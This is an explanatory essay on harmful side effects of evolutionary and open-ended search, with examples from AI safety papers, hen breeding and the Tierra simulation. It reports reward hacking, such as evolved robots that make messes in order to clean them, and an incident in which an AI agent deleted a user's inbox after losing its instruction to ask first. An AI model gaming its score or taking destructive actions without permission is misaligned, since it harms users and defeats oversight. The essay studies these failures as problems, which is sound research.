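# Harmful side effects of evolutionary and open-ended search, and ways to constrain them

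## What a side effect is in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps some of them for further variation. A candidate can be a computer program, a controller that steers a robot, an AI agent or a living animal. Breeders ran searches of this kind on livestock long before computer scientists took up the idea in the 1960s. The search needs only a way to produce variants and a score to compare them, so nobody has to understand why one candidate does better than another. If a high-scoring candidate causes damage that doesn't lower its score, the search keeps it and produces more like it. Researchers call such damage a negative side effect, meaning harm that a system causes while achieving its intended goal and that is not reflected in the score.

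### The loop, with and without a goal

Suppose an engineer wants a controller that makes a simulated robot walk across a room. The search program creates new controllers by making small random changes to copies of existing ones or by combining parts of two parents (variation). It runs each new controller in a trial and scores it with the fitness function, the measure used to decide which candidates to keep, which here might be the distance covered in one minute. It then keeps the high scorers as parents, discards the rest (selection), and repeats the process. After a few hundred rounds the controllers may walk well, although the engineer never described a gait. The engineer influences the result through the starting population, the rules of variation, the trial environment and the score. An event during the trial that doesn't change any score has no effect on which candidates survive.

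In this form, the score stands for progress towards a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that such a score is often a bad guide to ambitious goals, because the steps that lead to the goal may not look like progress. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, you must first push your fingers further in. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a maze full of dead ends, novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to find a controller that reached the exit than a search that rewarded progress. Its controllers for a simulated two-legged robot also walked significantly further.

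Novelty search is one form of open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new kinds of candidates instead of stopping at the best answer to one problem. An older form comes from artificial life, where researchers build digital worlds whose inhabitants have no final goal beyond survival and replication. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition that covers both. It assumes an observer who watches the system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the output at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always lowers the expected error. An open-ended system is both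 novel and learnable. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later output is no harder to predict.

*Quality Diversity* (2016) points out that novelty search gives up the ability to specify in advance what is good and what is bad. Quality-diversity search restores part of that ability by collecting the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a simple version, MAP-Elites. The program keeps an archive of earlier candidates and their scores, arranged as a grid with one cell for each combination of features, such as a robot's height and number of legs. It draws a candidate at random from the archive, modifies it, scores the result, and measures its features to find the right cell. Each cell keeps only its highest scorer, so a candidate competes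 only with others of its kind. The scores still come from a fitness function, however, so harm that the function omits doesn't count against a candidate in any cell.

### The vase and the mess

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) adapts the example to an office robot with an evolved controller. The robot reaches its destination, the only thing the fitness function rewards, but breaks an expensive vase on the way.

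Lehman distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving the intended goal. If the fitness function rewards the office robot for each mess it cleans up, evolution may produce a controller that makes messes in order to clean them, scoring highly but leaving the office no cleaner. His historical example is Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures in simulated physics. Sims rewarded forward motion, hoping to evolve walking, but early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that fell or somersaulted forward.

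Both faults come from an incomplete or incorrect fitness function, but engineers notice a hacked score more easily because the task is left undone. Lehman writes that the experimenter usually sees the absurd result, patches the function and runs the search again, sometimes only to find a new exploit. The robot that breaks the vase has still done its job, so the damage is easier to miss. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) observe in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that, in AI systems generally, side effects that prevent a system from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while those that don't are typically hard to identify at design time. The distinction between the two faults depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is "reach the far side and leave the office as it was", a robot that breaks a vase has failed at the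 task itself. The distinction works best when the goal is read narrowly, as the designer would have written it before the accident.

A side effect could in principle be good, but Amodei and colleagues expect the average one to be bad, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disruption moves things away from that arrangement. They add that what ultimately matters is whether anyone else is harmed, which they describe with the economic term "negative externality". In economics, this means harm to an uninvolved third party, such as when a mill pollutes a river from which other people drink. In evolutionary search, a negative externality is a side effect that harms someone or something other than the candidate that gains from it.

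Breaking the vase is an externality because the controller gets the score while the vase's owner bears the loss. If a gait ruins the robot's own motors shortly after the trial ends, the damage is a side effect but not an externality. A longer trial would expose the worn motors and lower that gait's score, but a broken vase would not reduce the distance walked, however long the trial lasted. Lehman sees a biological counterpart in the evolution of cooperation, which led social animals to take some account of one another's interests, but a robot with one narrow score has no comparable mechanism.

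### Harm outside the score

Let f(x) be the fitness of a candidate x and H(x) the harm it does. Ordinary selection favors higher f(x) regardless of H(x), so what happens to H depends on how harm affects fitness. If harm gets in the way of the task, selection already removes it. If harm has no effect on fitness, whether it persists is a matter of chance. If harm helps even a little, as when taking the shortest route means breaking a vase, selection increases H generation after generation, though nobody chose that. Amodei and colleagues stress that an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

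If candidate A has fitness f = 10 and harm H = 0, and candidate B has f = 11 and H = 8, selection on f alone keeps B, even though B causes eight more units of harm and is only one point fitter.

One basic remedy is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the score in proportion to measured harm. The search then maximises f(x) − λH(x), where λ (lambda) is the amount subtracted per unit of harm. A still scores 10 and B scores 11 − 8λ, so selection keeps B until λ exceeds 1/8. The other remedy is a constraint, a condition that a candidate must meet before the search may keep it, run it or use it as a parent. The search then maximises f(x) subject to H(x) ≤ c, and any limit c below 8 excludes B. Amodei and colleagues proposed both ideas in outline, as a preference for low-impact ways of reaching a goal and as a limited "budget" of impact. In economic policy, a pollution tax resembles the penalty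 and a legal limit on emissions resembles the constraint.

A third candidate shows how the choice of λ matters. Let C have f = 10.5 and H = 1.

| Candidate | f | H | f − λH at λ = 0.05 | at λ = 0.3 | at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| B | 11 | 8 | **10.6** | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| C | 10.5 | 1 | 10.45 | **10.2** | 9.9 |

A low penalty weight λ leaves B in front, a moderate weight selects the compromise C, and a high weight selects A. Under a constraint, C wins for any limit c from 1 up to just below 8. The penalty and the constraint differ when fitness f grows. At λ = 1, a later descendant of B with f = 20 and the same harm would score 12 and beat both rivals, because enough fitness can always outweigh a penalty. A limit of c = 5 would exclude that descendant however high its fitness. The constraint's weakness is that it treats every harm from 0 to 5 as equally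 acceptable.

Neither number comes from the search, so someone has to decide how many points of walking distance a vase is worth. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this is hard when the task and the harm are measured in different units and users differ in what they tolerate. In their earlier work, the agent instead minimises harm while giving up at most a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack. In the example, this rule would choose C with a slack of 0.5 and A with a slack of 1. They warn against using it where harm endangers safety, because the task still takes priority.

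*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things an objective omits when optimisation goes on for long enough. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective covers only J of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The first theorem states that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly to raise an attribute in its objective and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

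Their example is a service that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the service starts with 5 of each, for a total value of 20, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the operator optimises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The operator's measure rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

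The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources and that optimisation runs to completion, but a real search stops after a limited number of trials, and avoiding some harms takes no resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Their second theorem gives conditions for one. If the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set, and the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, then optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes value below any level one names.

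### Why H is missing

Designers often don't foresee the harm. A designer who worries about the vase can penalise breaking it, but there are many other possible harms, such as the short-circuited sockets and damaged walls that Amodei and colleagues mention. Lehman calls trying to write every contingency into a fitness function unrealistic, and at best tedious. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. The vacuum cleaner was not produced by evolutionary search, so the case is evidence about human foresight, which any fitness function relies on.

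In other cases people know of the harm but cannot measure it, or cannot practically measure it for every candidate. The content service can easily count clicks, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure. A search multiplies the work of measurement because it requires a score for thousands of candidates. Lehman gives the example of a carpet-cleaning robot. Careful testing before and after each run would show how well the robot cleans, but it is expensive, so an engineer may instead measure how much dirt the robot picks up. A robot selected on that measure might knock over a plant to get more dirt. Sensors alone do not solve the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that a robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that scratches are unwelcome.

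The simulator may also leave out anything a candidate could harm. Lehman points out that evolutionary robotics nearly always takes place in closed, bare worlds, with some walls and perhaps a light switch or some tokens to collect. Richer worlds are harder to model, slower to run and usually irrelevant to the research question. Nothing in a bare world can break, so side effects are, in his words, "often impossible by definition". In the notation above, H(x) = 0 for every candidate during the search, so a penalty subtracts nothing, whatever the value of λ, and every candidate passes the constraint. The harm first appears when the controller is deployed in a room with, say, a vase in it. Even a real-world test can fail to reveal the problem, because researchers often make the test room as bare as the simulated one and watch the robot closely through a single trial. Lehman suggests adding breakable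 things to simulated worlds. This would help, but engineers can add only the breakable things they think of.

When Lehman called side effects an under-studied part of evolutionary computation in 2019, most experiments stayed inside a simulator. AI agents now act on people's real accounts. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) recount a reported incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to a user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then began to delete the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. OpenClaw was not running an evolutionary search, and Sheth and colleagues present the incident only as a precursor of what open-ended agents might do. Still, it shows an adaptive system directly harming a user's property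 outside a simulator.

No list of harms can be complete for open-ended search, because its purpose is to produce things nobody has seen. Sheth and colleagues express this with a version of the constraint H(x) ≤ c in which an estimate replaces the true harm. At time t, the observer judges a product A acceptable if its expected harm, given what the observer knows then, is at most a threshold ε. Products that pass now can have successors that exceed the threshold later. The definition of novelty from Hughes and colleagues guarantees that some of those successors will be harder to predict, but not that they will be harmful. The formula describes how a safety check can go out of date, but not how often that happens.

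### Three levels of incentive

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three meanings of "the goal" of a search. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to obtain. It includes safety even if nobody writes that down, because someone who wants a useful robot presumably also wants it not to damage the office. The explicit incentives are the pressure that the algorithm actually applies, such as a fitness function or a rule about which individuals may reproduce. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have agent incentives, which are the drives they acquire.

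Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels by imagining that someone set up biological evolution to produce beneficial general intelligence. That goal is the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, with no requirement to be intelligent or beneficial. The agent incentives are human desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, which promoted survival and reproduction in the environment of human ancestors but no longer reliably do so. For example, people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

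Harm can enter at both gaps. Between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, H drops out of the score for the reasons already given. Between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives, a correct score can still produce the wrong drive. For example, if a search penalises broken vases but every vase in training is shiny, it may produce a robot that avoids shiny objects. That robot would score perfectly in training, then walk into an unglazed clay vase. A better fitness function would not have helped, because the existing one already scored every training vase correctly.

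In a search for one goal, the first gap is usually narrow. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy and add a term to the score when they find a fault. In open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues write, the explicit incentive is more like a speculative hypothesis about which conditions will lead to the desired results, among many others. They compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, and an engineer with a stated goal to the designer of a single product. Candidates adapt to the experimenter's rules and to one another, early accidents shape what can arise later, and a small change in the rules may show its effect only after many generations. The score may have no term that corresponds to the harmful outcome, and so no obvious place to subtract λH. It is also hard to learn from a failure, because a second run under amended rules may turn out differently for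 reasons unrelated to the amendment. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the general problem as a tension between creativity and control, and they leave open whether anyone can resolve it.

Their evidence from breeding and ecology is mixed on whether a stated goal makes a process easier to steer. Two cases fit the view that it does. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations by selecting for tameness itself. The people who released cane toads in Australia steered indirectly, by adding a species and relying on its effect on the rest of the ecosystem, and the toads caused ecological havoc without helping with the problem they were supposed to solve. But an attempt to increase honey production, which was also a clear goal, gave rise to "killer bees".

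## Hens bred for egg output: linked traits and harm to cage-mates

Poultry breeding is an evolutionary search in which the candidates are live birds and the score is largely each hen's egg record, which leaves out her effect on the birds around her. Laying hens sometimes pull out one another's feathers, and the pecking can lead to wounds, cannibalism and death. Farmers limit the damage by dimming the lights and trimming beaks, but Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) write in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* that trimming exposes billions of chickens a year to acute or chronic pain. Muir, of Purdue University, had by then spent decades working on an alternative, breeding hens that peck less by changing how the parents are chosen.

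### Choosing cages instead of hens

Muir's experiment began in 1982 with White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. He housed the daughters of each rooster together in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's results (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014). The hens had intact beaks. An unselected control line lived in one-bird cages, where no hen could peck another.

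| Group-selected line, yearly figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per 100 days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

"Eggs per hen housed" divides the cage's eggs by the number of hens that entered it, so every early death lowers the figure. It rose 2.6-fold, mostly because the hens lived about twice as long and partly because the laying rate of living hens rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. By the sixth generation, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as for control hens living alone (9.1%).

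A side-by-side comparison of stocks is better evidence of genetic change than a fall in deaths across generations, because conditions also vary from year to year. Ellen and colleagues mention a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation at two locations. Muir and colleagues describe a side-by-side comparison in which three stocks lived in 12-bird cages, again with intact beaks and under full light. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, against 54% of the unselected control stock and 89% of a commercial line. The commercial hens came from a later sample of the stock that had supplied the control. Between the two samples, the company had selected for productivity in single-bird cages.

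The commercial hens laid the most eggs when each hen lived alone, followed by the group-selected line and then the control, but in 12-bird cages the group-selected line laid the most. A companion paper with the same main title, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), compared the behaviour of the three stocks and found that the group-selected hens had significantly better plumage than the other two, a sign of less pecking. They also survived heat better, although the breeders had not selected for heat tolerance.

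The commercial line was bred outside the experiment, by different methods and for longer, so we can't attribute the gap between 54% and 89% to individual selection as confidently as we could in a controlled trial. Full light and untrimmed beaks also let the pecking get worse than it would on most farms. The question is how a company could improve every hen's egg record and end up with hens that did so badly together.

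### Traits that move together

One possible explanation is that breeders who select for a trait also change other traits that share its genes. Quantitative geneticists write the expected change over one generation as

Δz = Gβ.

Δz lists the change in the average of each trait, and β lists how strongly the breeder selects on each trait directly. G is a matrix of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries give the genetic variance of each trait, and its other entries give the covariances, which measure how far genetic differences in one trait go along with differences in another. Let trait 1 be egg output and trait 2 aggression, with invented values:

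G = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1).

A breeder who selects on eggs alone sets β = (1, 0). Egg output then changes by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and aggression by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5, so the hens become more aggressive even though the breeder did not select for aggression. If the covariance were −0.5, the same selection would make them less aggressive.

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give two causes of a genetic link between traits. A single gene may affect both traits (pleiotropy), or separate genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit them together (linkage). Feed, housing and illness also produce correlations between traits, which makes the genetic link hard to detect by observing the animals. The observed correlation can even have the opposite sign to the genetic one.

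Their review draws on more than 100 references about broilers (chickens raised for meat), turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. It suggests that the problem is common, though it doesn't cover laying hens. Broiler growth rose from 10 grams a day in 1960 to 45 in 1996. In one comparison, 9.7% of chicks from a 1991 commercial strain had died by 42 days of age, against 2.2% of chicks from a 1957 stock. A disorder of leg-bone growth affected 47.5% of the 1991 strain and 1.2% of the 1957 stock. The two stocks had different ancestors, so selection may not explain all of the difference. When researchers infected turkeys with the bacterium *Pasteurella multocida*, 72.1% of those selected for weight died, against 43.6% of unselected ones.

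Results for dairy cows were less consistent. In one selection experiment with only 20 animals, high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive again after calving and ordinary cows took 74. In a trial with 1,056 Jersey cows, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and another trial showed no significant difference in trend. Studies of udder swelling and other health problems also had conflicting results.

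Selection should oppose a side effect that reduces production, but farmers often removed that check. Breeding for muscle made male turkeys so heavy that they injured the females and could no longer mate naturally. Without intervention, the heaviest males would have left no offspring, but breeders switched to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. Beak trimming and dim lighting had a similar effect in laying hens by keeping aggressive stock profitable.

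Resource allocation theory offers another explanation for side effects. As *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* describes it, an animal has limited resources, so producing more milk leaves less for fertility, movement or immune defence. Better feed helps until resources run short again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes relies on the same kind of shared limit. Resource allocation theory gives breeders some reason to expect harm, but it does not identify which function will fail first. Rauw and colleagues call selection without knowledge of the underlying physiology "essentially a black box technique".

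### Holding one trait still

If breeders know that two traits are linked, they can try to improve one without changing the other. *Restricted Selection Indices* (Kempthorne and Nordskog, 1959) gives a method for this. A selection index is a weighted sum of an animal's measured traits, which breeders use to score the animal. A restricted index sets the weights so that the expected change in a protected trait is zero while the other traits improve as much as possible.

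In the example, the weights are 1 for eggs and −0.5 for aggression. Egg output then changes by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75, and aggression by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.

Preventing aggression from rising slows progress in egg output by more than the drop from 1 to 0.75 suggests, because the two indices have different spreads. If the measured traits have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the restricted index has a standard deviation √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 times that of the egg record alone. A breeder who keeps the same top share of hens then gets 0.75 / 1.12 ≈ 0.67 of the improvement that selection on eggs alone would bring, a loss of about a third.

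How much progress the breeder loses depends on how tightly the traits are linked. If r is the genetic covariance and both genetic variances are 1, the same calculation gives a relative gain of (1 − r²) / √(1 + r²). The breeder keeps 94% of the progress at r = 0.2, but only 14% at r = 0.9. At r = 1, no index can raise one trait without raising the other.

The weight of −0.5 works like a penalty, but the genetic covariances determine it, so the breeder does not have to decide how many eggs an injury is worth. The restriction holds the flock's average constant rather than limiting each candidate, so an aggressive hen can become a parent if her egg record is good enough and the other parents balance her out. The target can also be nonzero. Itoh and Yamada compare three later indices that make traits change in proportions fixed in advance, one of them a modification of Kempthorne and Nordskog's,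 and prove that they are equivalent.

All of this works only for a trait that someone has named and measured, and whose genetic correlations are known. Suppose the breeder estimates the covariance between eggs and aggression at 0.5 when it is really 0.7. With the same weights, aggression still rises by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per generation. Such errors are likely. Rauw and colleagues note that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise, differ between populations and depend on how common each gene variant is, which selection changes. When Muir's group selected quail on an index of two linked traits, the gains were smaller than expected from theory, and the group thinks the most likely reason was errors in the estimated variances and covariances.

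The restricted index prevents the harm the breeder listed, but it can increase an unlisted harm more than selection on eggs alone would. If a third trait, bone fragility, has a covariance of 0.3 with eggs and −0.4 with aggression, selection on eggs alone raises fragility by 0.3. The restricted index raises it by 0.3 + (−0.5)(−0.4) = 0.5, or about 0.45 at equal selection intensity.

The main obstacle to breeding against aggression is measuring it. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which selection on observed bouts of feather pecking significantly reduced the behaviour in three generations. But watching thousands of birds takes too long for a commercial programme. Observing the peckers also misses part of the problem, because a death from cannibalism depends on the victim's genes as well as the pecker's. Muir avoided the need for observers by recording what happened to the aggressor's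 cage-mates.

### Counting the harm to cage-mates

The theory behind this approach goes back to the geneticist Bruce Griffing in the 1960s. He added to each animal's own genetic effect on its performance (the direct effect) a second, heritable effect on the performance of every animal in its group. Geneticists now call this a social or indirect genetic effect. Piter Bijma, one of Ellen's co-authors, and other geneticists developed the idea into a measure of an animal's whole genetic contribution, the total breeding value:

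total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect on each group-mate,

where n is the size of the group. A hen's genes act once on her own egg record and n − 1 times on the records of others.

Suppose that calm hens in cages of four lay 250 eggs a year each. An aggressive hen lays 12 more, perhaps by keeping the others from the feeder, and causes each of her three cage-mates to lay 6 fewer. Her total breeding value, compared with a calm hen's, is 12 − 3 × 6 = −6.

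| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs per calm hen | Cage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 262 | 244 | 994 |
| 2 | 256 | 238 | 988 |
| 3 | 250 | 232 | 982 |
| 4 | 244 | – | 976 |

In every mixed cage, each aggressive hen lays 18 more eggs than each calm one, so a breeder who compares individual records chooses the aggressive hens as parents. But each aggressive hen that replaces a calm one lowers the cage total by 6 eggs. When every hen in the cage is aggressive, each lays 244 eggs, fewer than the calm hens they replaced. A breeder who compares cage totals keeps the calm family, because an all-calm cage produces 1,000 eggs and an all-aggressive cage produces 976. The 18 eggs that an aggressive hen takes from her cage-mates are an externality that her own record omits and the cage total includes.

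Testing each hen alone doesn't help, because with n = 1 the social term vanishes and the aggressive hen still looks 12 eggs better. Like Lehman's bare simulated worlds, a single-bird cage contains nothing the candidate could damage.

Δz = Gβ also covers this case if we treat the direct and social effects as two traits. Let V be the genetic variance of the direct effect and C its covariance with the social effect. Selection on the direct effect alone changes the two averages by V and C, so with n hens to a cage, the average hen's output changes by V + (n − 1)C. If C is negative enough, output falls even though the breeder is selecting for more of it. With V = 1, this happens when C is below −1/3 in a cage of four hens, or below −1/8 in a cage of nine, although Ellen and colleagues expect each hen's effect on any one cage-mate to be weaker in a larger group.

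Whether C is negative has to be measured. For survival in purebred hens, Ellen and colleagues report correlations between −0.31 and 0.18, none of them statistically significant. In the crossbred hens that farmers actually keep, the range was −0.83 to −0.37, meaning that birds with good genes for their own survival tended to shorten the lives of others. In mink, by contrast, animals that bit more also received more bites. Ellen and colleagues used the crossbred figures to predict how many days of survival the average hen would gain or lose in one generation at a standard selection intensity:

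| Cage-mates | Individual selection | Group selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 days | +10.5 days |
| Half-sisters | 0.0 days | +17.5 days |
| Full sisters | +8.1 days | +24.1 days |

Individual selection also works when cage-mates are sisters, because a hen with aggressive genes is then likely to be caged with hens that share them, and their pecking lowers her own record. For purebred hens, all the predictions were positive, and individual selection did as well as group selection even with unrelated cage-mates (9.7 days against 9.6).

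Experiments on Japanese quail had the parallel arms that the hen comparison lacked. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises one in which researchers limited access to the feeder and selected two lines for body weight. Over 23 rounds of selection, the line chosen on total breeding value gained 0.52 grams per hatch. The line chosen on direct effects alone gained nothing, and its mortality rose by 0.32 deaths per hatch. In a later experiment, Muir's group used the same selection method in both arms and varied only the cage-mates. The arm housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round and had 6.6% mortality, compared with 0.13 grams and 8.5% in the arm grouped at random. Housing relatives together made the selection score more accurate without a separate estimate of the social effect.

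These results don't settle the dispute over whether group selection explains cooperation in nature. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists the conditions that favour group selection: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and the complete loss of groups that fail. A breeder can create all of these conditions with cages and a rule about which families to keep, but most biologists think they are too rare in the wild for group selection to be a likely cause of cooperation there.

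### The price of the remedy, and current breeding goals

Muir's line shows that selecting hens partly for their effect on cage-mates can raise production as well as welfare, provided the animals will live in groups. Muir's hens produced less than the commercial line only in single-bird cages. However, choosing whole families increases inbreeding, so Ellen and colleagues advise combining group selection with methods that limit inbreeding. Shared cages also make it hard to tell which hen laid which egg.

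Ellen's group tested a design closer to commercial breeding for six generations and found a real but much smaller effect than in Muir's cages. The breeding candidates lived alone, and the researchers selected them on the survival of relatives that shared cages with four or five siblings. Survival data comes late in a hen's life, so the breeders had to mate many birds before they had much of it, which weakened the selection. In the three generations that had both high-survival and low-survival lines, the high-survival hens lived 26 to 29 days longer than the low-survival hens. The high-survival hens' lifespans differed from those of unselected controls by +13, −12 and +19 days. Selected hens also had fewer comb and toe wounds and showed less fear.

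The method gets harder to apply as groups grow. This matters because the European Union banned conventional cages from 2012, and the risk of feather pecking and cannibalism is higher in large groups. In a floor system or an aviary with hundreds of hens, nobody knows which birds interact, and a flock total averages over too many families to help breeders choose between them. Ellen and colleagues suggested sensors that track each bird's position, but no such system was available in 2014.

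Commercial breeding goals now include more than eggs. *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens*, published in February 2026, describes a line owned by the French company Novogen. Its breeding goal covers egg number, egg quality, body weight, livability (whether hens stay alive) and behavioural traits, which the paper calls "similar to most commercial layer lines". Most of the hens lived in group cages until a first round of selection at 64 weeks. The selected birds then moved to individual cages, where breeders could track each hen's performance until 90 weeks. This lets cage-mates affect a hen's record while still giving the company individual egg counts. The list of traits doesn't show how heavily each one counts, so livability could be a major goal or a minor correction. Many laying-hen programmes also test roosters through small groups of their daughters, and Ellen and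 colleagues point out that these tests include social effects even if breeders never model them.

Dairy breeders moved away from selecting mainly for milk only after fertility problems became apparent around 2000, according to a breeding textbook on the Dutch site Groen Kennisnet.

Selection for eggs alone doesn't always raise mortality. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, published in December 2025, describes an Egyptian experiment in which researchers selected hens of a local strain for egg number or egg weight over four generations. Mortality averaged under 5% per generation and did not differ significantly between the selected lines and the control. Four generations is a short trial, but the result illustrates how the sign and size of the correlations vary between stocks.

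A cage total also misses some harms. Pecking lowers it because pecking kills hens and reduces the number of eggs, but pain that leaves survival and laying unchanged would not lower it, and neither would pollution from the farm. Muir and colleagues suggest that calmer hens might make it possible to keep birds at higher density, under brighter light or in larger groups. Such changes may offset the welfare gain, so whether the hens would be better off depends on how farmers keep them, which the breeding programme does not control.

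### Killer bees and cane toads

Muir could have ended his experiment by not breeding the next generation. But the "killer bees" and cane toads that Ecoffet and colleagues cite as warnings could not be recalled once they had spread. The two cases also differ in how closely they resemble selection.

The bees are the closer match to the hens, because in both cases people pursued one output, honey for the bees, and got aggression as well. The bees descend from African honey bees that researchers brought to Brazil in the 1950s for breeding. The African bees already defended their nests fiercely when they arrived, so the aggression did not build up as a correlated response over generations of selection for honey. Colonies then escaped and interbred with local bees, and after that natural selection determined which of them left descendants. A restricted index or a test of whole colonies might have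 helped inside the breeding programme, but neither could do anything after the escape, because both depend on someone choosing the parents.

Cane toads were an existing species that people introduced to Australia to control beetles in sugar cane, so selection played no part in their release. The toads' poison killed native predators that tried to eat them. This was an externality like the pecking in Muir's cages, but there was no equivalent of a cage's total egg output in which the loss would show up. In an engineered search, the nearest equivalent to the toads' release is deploying a finished candidate in surroundings where nobody has tested it. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude from such cases that we should be humble about predicting effects in complex ecologies. They chose both cases as examples of failure, so the two don't show how often releases of this kind turn out well.

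## Parasites in Tierra, and how far evolved outcomes can be foreseen

Researchers who study evolving computer programs can test whether an outcome was bound to happen, because they can rerun a whole history with one condition changed and inspect every program. This is impossible with a real release such as that of the cane toads. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes an early system of this kind. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, simulated a computer, which he called Tierra, and put one self-copying program into its memory. The program had no task to perform. Within a few million steps, the memory typically contained programs that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' code.

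### Memory, time and copying

Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of memory and has its own simulated processor, and the system runs the processors in turn, each for a short slice of time. Ray's starting program, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. To copy itself, it finds its beginning and end, calculates its length from them, allocates a free block of that length and copies its instructions into the block one at a time. The new program then gets its own processor and starts copying itself. Making one copy takes a little over 800 executed instructions.

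Once about 375 programs fill 80% of Tierra's memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs to make room for new ones. It deletes from the front of a queue, where older programs tend to be, and programs move forward when they make errors. Tierra introduces variation by randomly flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and it flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate. A program succeeds if it leaves copies before the reaper deletes it, and Tierra does not calculate a fitness score.

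Two of Ray's design choices made parasites possible. A program may write only to its own block of memory and the block it has requested for its offspring, but it may read and run instructions anywhere. Programs also find routines by label instead of address. Each label is a short pattern of instructions that do nothing else, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest match, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. If a program lacks the routine it needs, the nearest match may lie inside a neighbour.

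### One flipped bit and an arms race

In the ancestor, one label marks the start of the copying routine and another marks the end of the program. The two labels differ by a single bit, in instruction 42. If an error flips that bit, the new program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring have no copying routine and can't reproduce alone, but they can reproduce near an ancestor because they search for the routine, find the neighbour's and run it on their own processors. Ray called these programs parasites.

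In some runs, programs of 79 instructions became dominant, and at least some of them resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a single parasite between two programs of one resistant type, it reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas parasites placed with the ancestor persisted indefinitely. New parasites kept appearing and failing while the 79-instruction programs dominated. Occasionally, a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. It descended in one step from the 45-instruction parasite, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one. Ray tested 15 parasites of that length against the resistant host, and only this one could persist.

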